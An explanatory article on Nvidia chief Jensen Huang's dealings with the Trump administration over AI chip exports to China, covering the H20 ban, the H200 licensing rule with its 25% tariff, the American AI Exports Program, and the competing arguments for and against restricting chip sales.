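# Jensen Huang, the second Trump administration and the "American AI stack"

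## Huang's dealings with Trump and the chip decisions, January 2025 to October 2026

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips that advanced AI runs on. He has been its chief executive since 1993, except for eleven days in November 2026 between his resignation and reinstatement. Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, Huang has dealt with him directly over which of those chips Nvidia may sell to China. Huang argues that the United States gains more when the world builds on the "American AI stack" than when Washington withholds it. The phrase refers to the layers of AI technology (chips, data centres, software, models and applications) supplied by US companies. His opponents answer that the most powerful chips would help China, a military and commercial rival, catch up. Between April 2025 and January 2026, US policy went from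 blocking a weakened Nvidia chip to licensing one with more than six times its computing power.

Nvidia started out making graphics processors for video games. These chips perform thousands of simple calculations at once, and training a neural network consists largely of such calculations. In 2006 the company introduced CUDA, a programming platform that let researchers use its chips for general computing and that ties their code to Nvidia hardware. AI companies now link tens of thousands of these chips to train a single large model, and need many more to answer users' requests. Governments treat the chips as strategic goods because a country whose companies cannot buy enough of them can train fewer and smaller models.

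### Export controls and the three chips

Export controls are US rules that forbid the sale of listed technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies apply to BIS for export licences, and BIS decides together with other agencies, sometimes attaching conditions. Under a "presumption of denial", the agencies reject an application unless the applicant can show a strong reason for an exception. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application on its facts. The 2018 act also lets BIS change its rules without advance notice or public comment, according to the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), so a president can change the policy within days.

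Washington has barred Nvidia from selling its leading AI processors to China since 2022, and Fortune (2025) described Huang as a longtime critic of the controls, who complained that they would encourage Chinese alternatives and freeze American companies out. BIS measures a chip mainly by its "total processing performance", or TPP: the number of trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second therefore scores 8,000. Three Nvidia chips matter to the events below, and Nvidia's specifications give these figures for them. (Its brochures often print speeds twice as high for the two stronger chips, which assume that the chip can skip half the calculations.)

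| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Sale to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 4.0 terabytes per second | Licence required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 4.8 terabytes per second | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 4,500 trillion | about 36,000 | about 8 terabytes per second | Not approved |

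Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under limits that the Biden administration set in October 2023. For a chip of its size and density, those limits began at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 has a TPP of 2,368. Richard Windsor, an industry analyst cited by Mobile World Live, put its computing throughput at 14% of that of Nvidia's high-end chip of the time, close to the 15% that the specifications imply. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can fetch data, is more than 80% of the H200's. Bandwidth often limits the speed of inference, the process in which a finished model answers questions. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for inference, and Chinese companies wanted it for inference.

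### From the first meeting to the H20 ban

Huang and Trump met at the White House on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the inauguration, and discussed chips and AI policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek had startled investors that month with a cheap and capable model. Trump afterwards called it a good meeting with Huang but would not predict what he would do about exports. No new chip rule followed immediately. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley jointly called for controls on the H20, one of the chips DeepSeek had used.

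Any list of such meetings is an incomplete record of Huang's contact with Trump. Huang testified under oath to House investigators on 1 December 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). He spoke with Trump a handful of times in a year, generally by phone, and usually left the room to take the call alone, according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*. His other main contact was the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS. A decision that seems to result from a public meeting may have resulted from a private call, or from neither.

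The events of April 2025 show how hard it is to infer influence from timing. On Friday 4 April, when the chip industry expected curbs on the H20 very soon, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, at a reported price of $1 million a head. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, a report for the broadcaster NPR, cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the plan. Both said that officials had worked on the restrictions for months, were ready to impose them that week, and put them on hold after the dinner. One said the change came after Nvidia had promised new investment in American AI data centres. The reporters did not know whether Huang spoke to Trump at the dinner. The White House and the Commerce Department did not answer their questions, and Nvidia declined to comment.

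NPR published that account on the afternoon of Wednesday 9 April. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, as the company later disclosed in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the feature that made it useful for inference. On Monday 14 April officials told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report reprinted by Fidelity. They cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

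On Monday 14 April, Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States, the pledge that, by some accounts, had won the H20 its reprieve. The same day, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, called for "strict and simple export controls" against China. Investors learned of the licence requirement only on Tuesday, when Nvidia said it expected to write off about $5.5 billion in H20 stock and purchase commitments. Its shares fell about 5% in late trading, according to *Trump's Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America's AI policy* (Goldman, 2025). Some of Nvidia's largest customers had received no warning either, according to a Reuters report repeated by Data Center Dynamics, though the company had known about the requirement for days. On 17 April, Huang was in Beijing at the invitation of a trade organisation.

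NPR's report and the filing can be reconciled in two ways. Officials may have shelved the restrictions after the dinner and revived them within five days. Or they may have shelved only a published rule and restricted Nvidia by letter instead. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company this way, and the word "informed" in Nvidia's filing is consistent with such a letter. Another of NPR's sources said a staff shortage at BIS had already been holding up the published rule. In either case, the dinner and an investment pledge of half a trillion dollars did not keep the H20 on sale.

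Chinese technology companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, stocking up because they too expected a ban. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for the quarter that ended on 27 April, $1 billion less than it had estimated, because it could reuse some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the ban took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

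### The diffusion rule, the Gulf and the return of the H20

Huang was back at the White House on 30 April, among the chief executives whom Trump had invited to an event on investment in the United States. He told reporters that day that America needed to speed up the spread of its AI technology, and that he wanted the export rules changed. The Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule in its last week in office. The rule would have extended export licensing, which already covered China and other adversaries, to most of the world. Eighteen close partners could have bought advanced chips almost freely, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could have bought none. About 120 other countries would each have been limited to 790 million TPP through 2027. That is equivalent to about 50,000 H200 chips, at 15,832 TPP each, which is fewer than one large data centre may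 hold.

Commerce officials confirmed on 7 May that they would drop the diffusion rule, and BIS announced the repeal on 13 May, two days before companies would have had to comply. That day Huang was in Riyadh with Trump's tour of the Gulf states, and Nvidia announced the sale of 18,000 of its newest Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. The tour went on to Abu Dhabi, where a very large AI campus was planned. The rule had placed both Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in its middle group. After the repeal, Gulf sales still needed licences under earlier controls, and only in November 2025 did the Commerce Department authorise exports of up to 35,000 top Blackwell chips each to Humain and the Emirati company G42. The trip cannot explain the repeal, because officials had decided on it before the trip began. Nvidia had been attacking the rule since January.

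Huang had so far won no concessions on China. He met Trump at the White House again on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had assured it of licences. Lutnick's explanation did not involve Huang. He said the administration had made the H20 part of its trade bargain with Beijing, which was then restricting exports of the rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers need. In the same month, Trump signed an order to promote exports of the American AI stack, a policy that his AI adviser David Sacks had championed. The meeting, the trade bargain and the export policy could each have contributed to the reversal, and the timing does not show which did.

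BIS did not issue the licences in July. Huang saw Trump again on 6 August, and within days BIS began to issue them and the terms became public. Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales to China. Trump told reporters on 11 August that he had asked Huang for 20% and that Huang had talked him down. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". Others pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 act forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application.

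The government never settled the legal form of this revenue share. Nvidia told investors at the end of August that officials expected 15% or more of the proceeds but had published no regulation requiring it. There was also little revenue to share, because Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to July, and Beijing was by then discouraging its companies from buying them. Nvidia's sales to customers with a billing address in China fell to $2.8 billion in that quarter, from $3.7 billion a year earlier.

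### Blackwell refused, the H200 approved

In August, Trump had floated the idea of a weakened Blackwell chip for China. In late October, on his way to meet President Xi Jinping in South Korea, he said he might raise Blackwell with Xi, but after the meeting he said they had not discussed it. In a television interview on 2 November, he said China could deal with Nvidia, though not for the most advanced chips. Two days later, the White House confirmed that it had no interest in selling Blackwell there for the time being. Huang had said publicly that he wanted the sale, but as of early December 2026 he had still not secured it.

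Congress was meanwhile considering the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia disliked even more. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October. It would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries under an arms embargo. Microsoft and Amazon, both large buyers of Nvidia's chips, supported it. Nvidia lobbied against it, arguing that no American customer was short of chips. On 3 December Huang met Trump at the White House and Republican senators at the Capitol, and told reporters that the measure would do the United States more harm than the diffusion rule. Negotiators left it out of the final text released on 7 December. White House officials had also opposed it, so Nvidia's lobbying was one of several pressures on the negotiators.

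The next day, five days after his meeting with Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a payment of 25%. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, traces the rule that followed to this announcement. The H200 is from the generation before Blackwell, but it performs nearly seven times as many operations per second as the H20, which the administration had blocked eight months earlier.

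The negotiation over the 25% share became public only a year later, when Cameron (2026) reported Huang's testimony to the House investigators in the Newsweek article *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. According to Huang, Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds. Huang thought that too high and suggested 15%, the rate already agreed for the H20. Trump then decided on 25%, and Huang accepted. Huang testified that he would have liked a lower figure, but he also called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us". He said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same share of Blackwell sales. Trump described similar bargaining over the August deal, in which he named a figure and Huang proposed a lower one. Huang's account is one side's recollection, though he gave it under oath and it hardly flatters him. The account does not date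 the negotiation, so it cannot establish that the two men agreed on 25% at the meeting of 3 December.

### The January 2026 rule and how the payment works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a regulation on 15 January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for buyers in China or Macau, provided the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, though its TPP is only just below the limit. The B200 meets neither condition. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, justified the change in a bureau statement, saying that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

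The conditions are numerous. An exporter must certify that:

- American customers will suffer no delay in their own orders, and production for China will take no foundry capacity from chips meant for them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use of the chips;
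- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test samples from every shipment, on American soil, before export.

The applicant must also list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The first two conditions have much the same aim as the GAIN AI Act, the clause that Nvidia had helped to defeat in December. The Act would have written priority for American buyers into statute, whereas a BIS rule leaves the judgement to the executive, which can amend the rule quickly.

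The 25% comes from a separate tariff, not from any of these conditions. On 14 January, the day before the rule took effect, Trump signed Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation puts a 25% tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips that enter the United States but are not intended for use there, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The performance thresholds match those of the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

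The United States can collect an import tariff on Nvidia's H200 sales to China because the January rule routes the chips through the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips would otherwise go directly to Chinese customers. The rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, keeps the presumption of denial for shipments from anywhere else, and requires testing in an American laboratory. Each batch therefore flies from Taiwan to the United States, where Nvidia pays the tariff at the border and the laboratory tests samples before the chips go on to China. On a batch that customs values at $1 billion, the Treasury receives $250 million.

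Newsweek calls this payment a licensing fee, and Huang also described it to the committees as part of a licensing arrangement. That is a fair commercial description, since no sale goes ahead without the payment, but legally it is an import duty. It was probably designed that way because a tariff on imports does not openly conflict with the constitutional ban on export taxes or the 2018 act's ban on licence fees, whereas the 15% share risked doing so. A court might still consider the purpose of the detour rather than its form.

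Trump travelled to China later in 2026. The January rule still governed H200 sales, and by November the Commerce Department had approved close to 580,000 of the chips under it. Blackwell stayed off the list.

On 8 October 2026 Trump honoured a group of scientists and executives at a summit on American science (The White House, *President Trump Presents National Medals of Science and National Medals of Technology*, 2026). Huang received the National Medal of Science, along with Elon Musk, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su (PBS News, *Trump awards Elon Musk the National Medal of Science*, 2026), but no chip decision accompanied the medal. By the end of the month, Huang's dealings with the administration were under investigation in Congress because of a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought Nvidia's chips.

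## The case for exporting the American AI stack

Huang defends Nvidia's foreign sales with an argument about platforms, which are products that other companies build on. He set it out on 3 December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the same day he met Trump and Republican senators. In the transcript, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (CSIS, 2025), he divided AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Nvidia works near the bottom, so it can sell to almost every company above it, whichever model or application succeeds.

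### Huang's argument

Developers tend to stay with the platform they learn. Programs written for CUDA rely on Nvidia's libraries of ready-made code, so moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. Each new user also adds tools and expertise that make CUDA more attractive to the next. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, cites a precedent from mobile phones in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. The European GSM standard defeated the technically better American CDMA standard because more companies adopted GSM, and by 2014 it had over 90% of the market. The comparison is imperfect because many manufacturers could make GSM equipment, while Nvidia alone controls CUDA, which gives foreign governments a reason to look for alternatives that they didn't have with GSM.

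Huang argues that a ban on sales to China gives Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, a huge market without American competition. He told CSIS that this had already happened with 5G mobile networks. Huawei had a billion Chinese phone users to itself, grew large by serving them, and then exported its equipment to countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Huang expects the same to happen with AI. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, the revenue pays for better chips, Chinese programmers write software for those chips, and China then exports the complete stack.

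He supported the prediction with growth rates, saying that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20% to 30%. At those rates, a Chinese industry one-tenth the size of its competitors would catch up in about five years. This assumes that the doubling continues, which becomes harder as an industry grows.

Foreign sales also pay for American research. The America First Policy Institute calculates that American chip companies hold about half the world market, although US demand is only about a fifth of the total, so they could not sustain their current research on domestic sales. This argument supports exports in general better than it supports exports to China. Huang has called China a $50 billion opportunity, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*. Nvidia's revenue recently reached $115.8 billion in one quarter,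 according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026). At that rate, China would provide only about 11% of revenue even if Huang meant $50 billion every year. In the spring of 2026, he said the company's forecast included nothing from China. At CSIS, he argued that no other market could replace China, the world's second largest for technology. That gives Nvidia a reason to want the revenue, but its research does not depend on it.

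Huang does not propose to sell everything to everyone. At CSIS he ranked three aims. The government should keep sensitive technology from adversaries, American companies should get the best chips first, and only then should the United States spread its technology around the world. A year later he gave the Senate Banking Committee three principles in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026):

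- The United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.
- Americans should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.
- Open models, which researchers can examine and improve, are important to America's freedom to innovate.

He had made the same case at greater length two days earlier, in a five-page statement to House investigators. In that statement, printed in Kanchwala's *Read Jensen Huang's Full Opening Statement To Congress*, he called victory in the AI competition necessary for a "national mission to foster American democratic values around the world", a phrase he left out of the Senate version. He also argued for building the world's AI on American technology, saying that exports create opportunities for American models and companies and strengthen the US government's influence, according to *黄仁勋呼吁支持发展开源人工智能模型*,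 Liu's (2026) summary for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He added that access to advanced technology carries risks and that national security must set the boundaries. He therefore accepts that some sales are too dangerous, but disagrees with his critics about which ones.

Huang told reporters in December 2025 that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but in the same conversation he criticised the GAIN AI Act, which would have made that priority law, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*.

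### Selling to allies and selling to China

Huang's phrase "the world's AI infrastructure" covers both supplying allies and neutral countries before China can and supplying China itself. These proposals depend on different premises, so a policymaker can accept the first and reject the second.

| Premise | Selling to allies and neutral countries | Selling to China |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers stay with the platform they start on | Needed | Needed, even if Beijing presses them to switch |
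| China will soon export a rival stack | Needed, or there is no hurry | Needed |
| Buyers will not pass chips to forbidden users | Needed | Needed for military users inside China |
| Lost sales in China would slow Huawei | Not needed | Needed |
| The benefit exceeds the help to Chinese AI | Needed only if chips reach China | Needed |

The case for exporting to allies is easier to make. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht argues that early exports would give American companies lasting revenue, undercut later Chinese exports and improve American products through wider use. He thinks the opportunity will last only a few years. China cannot yet make enough chips to export a competing stack at scale, but it is increasing production.

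The same shortage weakens the case for selling to China. Huang assumes that Huawei needs Chinese customers' money to improve. If factory capacity limits Huawei instead, it will sell every chip it can make whether or not Nvidia competes. Nvidia's sales in China could then even help Huawei abroad by freeing some of its chips for export.

Nvidia also needs a chip that is strong enough for Chinese companies to prefer it to Huawei's but too weak to eliminate the American lead. Huang said in December 2025 that China would not accept degraded chips, Fortune reported. As Huawei improves, Nvidia needs stronger chips to compete, so Washington has to keep loosening its limits if it wants Nvidia to stay competitive in China.

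The best argument for selling chips to China is that the models Chinese companies give away could otherwise spread demand for Huawei's chips. Huang met privately with members of Congress in May 2025, and according to a source whose account Benzinga repeated, the concern was that developers around the world might start to want Huawei's chips if DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on them, or if a later Chinese open model ran best on them. On this view, keeping Chinese programmers on CUDA protects Nvidia's position in countries such as India and Brazil. The argument links selling to China with exporting the American stack to other countries, but it assumes that Chinese models will spread, which many supporters of the American stack want to prevent.

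### How far the administration agrees

David Sacks, the White House "AI and crypto czar" in 2025 and still an adviser to Trump in late 2026, adopted Huang's argument about Huawei almost unchanged. When Nvidia announced in July 2025 that it would resume H20 sales to China, Sacks said the sales would deprive Huawei of a giant home market that it could use to grow and compete globally. Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, was blunter, telling CNBC that month that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to the American stack, while withholding the three best grades of chip. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, disputed the idea of addiction in testimony to a House committee in January 2026, which FDD published as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). By then the administration had exceeded the limit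 Lutnick described by approving the H200, which is only one generation behind Blackwell.

Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, who worked under Sacks, defined the race with China as a contest to have most of the world using American chips, models and applications, and said that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, though he had no practical way to count them on Chinese systems. Market share is also ambiguous when a Chinese model runs on Nvidia chips, because the United States gains share in chips while China gains share in models.

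Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised a similar objection at the same event, arguing that chip sales to China defeat the purpose because even older chips help Chinese companies improve the models that compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress. Beijing had just told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and Axios suggested that Chinese officials might agree with Krishnan. If they do, they have a reason to keep blocking the purchases his strategy depends on.

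The revenue share fits poorly with this reasoning, because if extra revenue makes Huawei stronger, giving Washington part of its China revenue makes Nvidia weaker. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, put less weight on market share than Krishnan did. He places national security before commercial success, and said at a December 2026 hearing that the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

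### The American AI Exports Program

Trump made the case for exports official policy on 23 July 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". The order created a programme for selling complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. After leaving government, Dean Ball, the order's main staff author, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* that the government wanted to help American companies build data centres abroad while they still led the market. Many foreign governments want their most sensitive computing done inside their borders, but small national data centres are expensive to run, and American loans could make them affordable.

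Ball also explained why the order covers models as well as chips. He wrote that if the United States subsidised a foreign data centre that then ran Chinese models, the result might well be "a strategic loss". This is a stricter test for exports than Nvidia's commercial interest, since Nvidia earns the same from a chip whichever country's model runs on it. The same reasoning also counts against selling chips to China, where they will mostly run Chinese models.

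The programme applies only to sales outside China. In the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said its purpose was to export AI "to allies around the world". On 1 April 2026 the department invited groups of companies to apply as "pre-set" consortia, each ready to deliver a full stack. Under the department's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, American officials present the approved packages to foreign governments as a standing offer. The rules exclude Chinese companies and technologies, and successful applicants can get faster export licence reviews, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The department also plans "on-demand" consortia, which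 companies would form for a particular deal and which would need to cover only the layers that the deal requires.

The Commerce Department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) announced that companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline. The applications show that American companies want the government's help, but not how much foreign governments want to buy. Ball himself thinks the consortia were a mistake and would let individual companies apply. Amazon, for instance, works closely with Anthropic but also sells other companies' models, and he saw no reason to make it choose one role.

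Money is the larger problem. The Export-Import Bank had about $100 billion left to lend in September 2025, and the International Development Finance Corporation may invest up to $205 billion over six years, according to the America First Policy Institute. Neither agency reserves this money for AI, and the bank's chairman has said he wants to spend on minerals, nuclear power and gas. By comparison, the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure planned to spend at least $660 billion in 2026. The institute supports the programme but considers its incentives too weak to attract the big companies, and recommends reserving about $75 billion for it.

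Buyers may also hesitate. Leicht warns that countries such as Germany, France and South Korea want control over their own AI systems and may see a full American stack as a new form of dependence. Huang and Krishnan value the features that make the stack hard to leave, but those features give these governments a reason not to adopt it. Leicht suggests letting buyers control part of the equipment, at least after a few years, and warns Washington against using trade or military pressure to force sales.

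### Chinese open-weight models

Huang and the administration clashed in July 2026 over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released one, Kimi K3, that rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and officials in Washington were debating how to respond. The White House accused Moonshot of stealing Anthropic's technology. Huang opposed possible sanctions and argued that American companies should remain free to use Chinese open models (Liang, *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI*, 24 July 2026).

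The same day, Huang used his first post on X to share a letter defending open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Three days later Nvidia published a second letter, which argued that broad restrictions would weaken defences against cyberattacks and concentrate power in a few companies. On 28 July Huang took the argument to senators and, reportedly, to Lutnick. Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, found Huang's argument compelling and doubted that Congress could "put back in the bottle" a technology already so widespread (The Straits Times, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*, 2026).

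The list of signatories shows how much interests within the American stack differ. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from closed models, and free Chinese models take customers from them. The Straits Times noted that Nvidia can gain from those same Chinese models, because customers who pay less for models can spend more on the hardware that runs them. Huang's arguments about security and research may still be right, but his preferred policy could raise America's share of chips while lowering its share of models, whereas Ball and Krishnan wanted both to rise.

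Huang's House statement in December was more guarded. EconoTimes reported that he said Americans should be able to use both open and closed models, provided the models have been rigorously evaluated, have suitable safeguards and comply with US law and national security requirements. Under those conditions, a government could restrict a Chinese model it considered dangerous without contradicting him.

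### "China is going to win the AI race"

On 5 November 2025, Huang told the Financial Times on the sidelines of its conference in London that "China is going to win the AI race". The White House had ruled out Blackwell sales to China the day before. A week earlier, at Nvidia's conference in Washington, he had said that the United States could lose the race but was "well ahead today".

Among his reasons, Huang said that Beijing was subsidising electricity to encourage companies to run Chinese chips, while American states were considering rules that could add up to "50 new regulations", as Axios reported. He complained to the Financial Times of Western "cynicism" about AI and called for more optimism. Hours later he issued a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that America had to win "by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". Combs (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen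 Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*, linked the episode to his failure to obtain permission for Blackwell sales.

In the statement, Huang replaced his prediction of a Chinese victory with a description of a close race that America could still win. The two are strictly compatible, since a country slightly behind can still win. He did not retract his complaints about energy, subsidies and regulation, but he added a point about developers, which brought the subject back to exports.

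At CSIS four weeks later, he joked that the remark had been "a very good headline" and said the press had left out the qualifications. He then compared the two countries layer by layer.

| Layer | Huang's assessment, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much as the United States |
| Chips | The United States is several generations ahead |
| Infrastructure | China builds much faster; an American AI data centre takes about three years |
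| Models | The best American models are about six months ahead; China is far ahead in open models |
| Applications | The Chinese public is much more optimistic about AI, which favours adoption |

These estimates come from an interested party, and some are rhetorical, such as Huang's remark that China can put up a hospital in a weekend. They still show that "nanoseconds" was never a measurement, because a lead of several generations in chips and six months in models is far larger.

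Opponents of chip sales can use the comparison against Huang. If China has more power and builds faster, while the United States leads in chips, selling chips gives China the layer it lacks. China's cheap electricity and light regulation give America reason to build power stations and simplify its rules, but not to sell processors to a competitor.

Huang's best reply is that cheap electricity partly makes up for inferior chips. A Chinese company can link more of Huawei's less efficient processors and, with subsidised power, still afford to run them. A ban then hurts China less than the gap between individual chips suggests, while Nvidia still loses its customers. Huang made a similar point in 2026 when he said that China had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. But cheap power helps only a company that can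 get enough processors, so the reply depends on how many Huawei can make. And if China really has all the chips it needs, Nvidia will struggle to win back the customers whose money is supposed to be strengthening Huawei.

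## The case for restricting chips, and the evidence on each point of dispute

Opponents of chip sales can accept most of the comparison Huang made at CSIS. China has plenty of engineers, electricity and state money, but it is short of computing power, or "compute". If the United States leads because it has more compute, each chip sold to China narrows the lead.

### The restriction case

David Feith, a former Trump official now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called compute China's "principal chokepoint" in *AI and the American Dream*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. He relied on two estimates. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, had calculated that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington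 think tank, expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 top Blackwell chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million it expected for the United States.

Both men advocate tight controls, but Huawei's own plans support their argument. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) pointed out that Huawei's published roadmap had no chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

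Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that AI more capable than almost all humans would require millions of chips, and that companies would reach that scale in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get the chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might devote more of its effort to military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead. Amodei has a commercial interest too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

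The case for restriction is also economic. A chip can run any model, so a customer who buys American hardware can use it to compete with American software. Feith argued that large sales to China would help its companies train better models, build stronger cloud services and export both to other countries. He still wants the United States to "export confidently to allies", and he disagrees with Huang mainly about China. AI Frontiers is more skeptical of hardware sales in general and would prefer that American cloud companies rent out chips kept in the United States or closely allied countries. The companies could then vet their customers, watch for forbidden uses and earn continuing income.

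### Whether sales slow Huawei

Huang says that a ban gives Huawei the customers and money it needs to catch up. Nvidia has sold very little in China since 2025, which partly tests this claim. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) concluded that Chinese-made chips had cornered the market and that the H200 had come too late.

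Washington's ban started the decline, but Beijing prolonged it. After Trump cleared the H200, China's planning agency insisted on reviewing each purchase and approved almost none for months. In the summer of 2026, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Regulators wanted most of each company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

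Feith suggested several motives for the delay. Some officials may want to force Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, or China may be waiting for Blackwell or getting better chips by smuggling and renting. Whatever the reason, an American licence does not reduce Huawei's revenue if Beijing blocks the purchase.

Huawei has also struggled to take advantage of its protected market because it cannot make enough chips. At Washington's urging, the Netherlands keeps the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, therefore uses older machines that must expose some layers of a chip several times, which adds steps and defects. In early 2025 Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* cited a Financial Times report that SMIC had raised the share of usable chips from its AI chip line from 20% to 40%, which still left most of them unusable. Huawei also depended on imported high-bandwidth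 memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Washington had restricted sales of it to China in December 2024.

AI Frontiers put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 AI chips, too few to meet China's own demand, and said the company was not yet exporting any. Chinese demand remained high in 2026, when US chipmakers sought licences to send China 3.4 million chips. Feith pointed out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. Their statements are evidence against Huang's remark that China has all the chips it needs.

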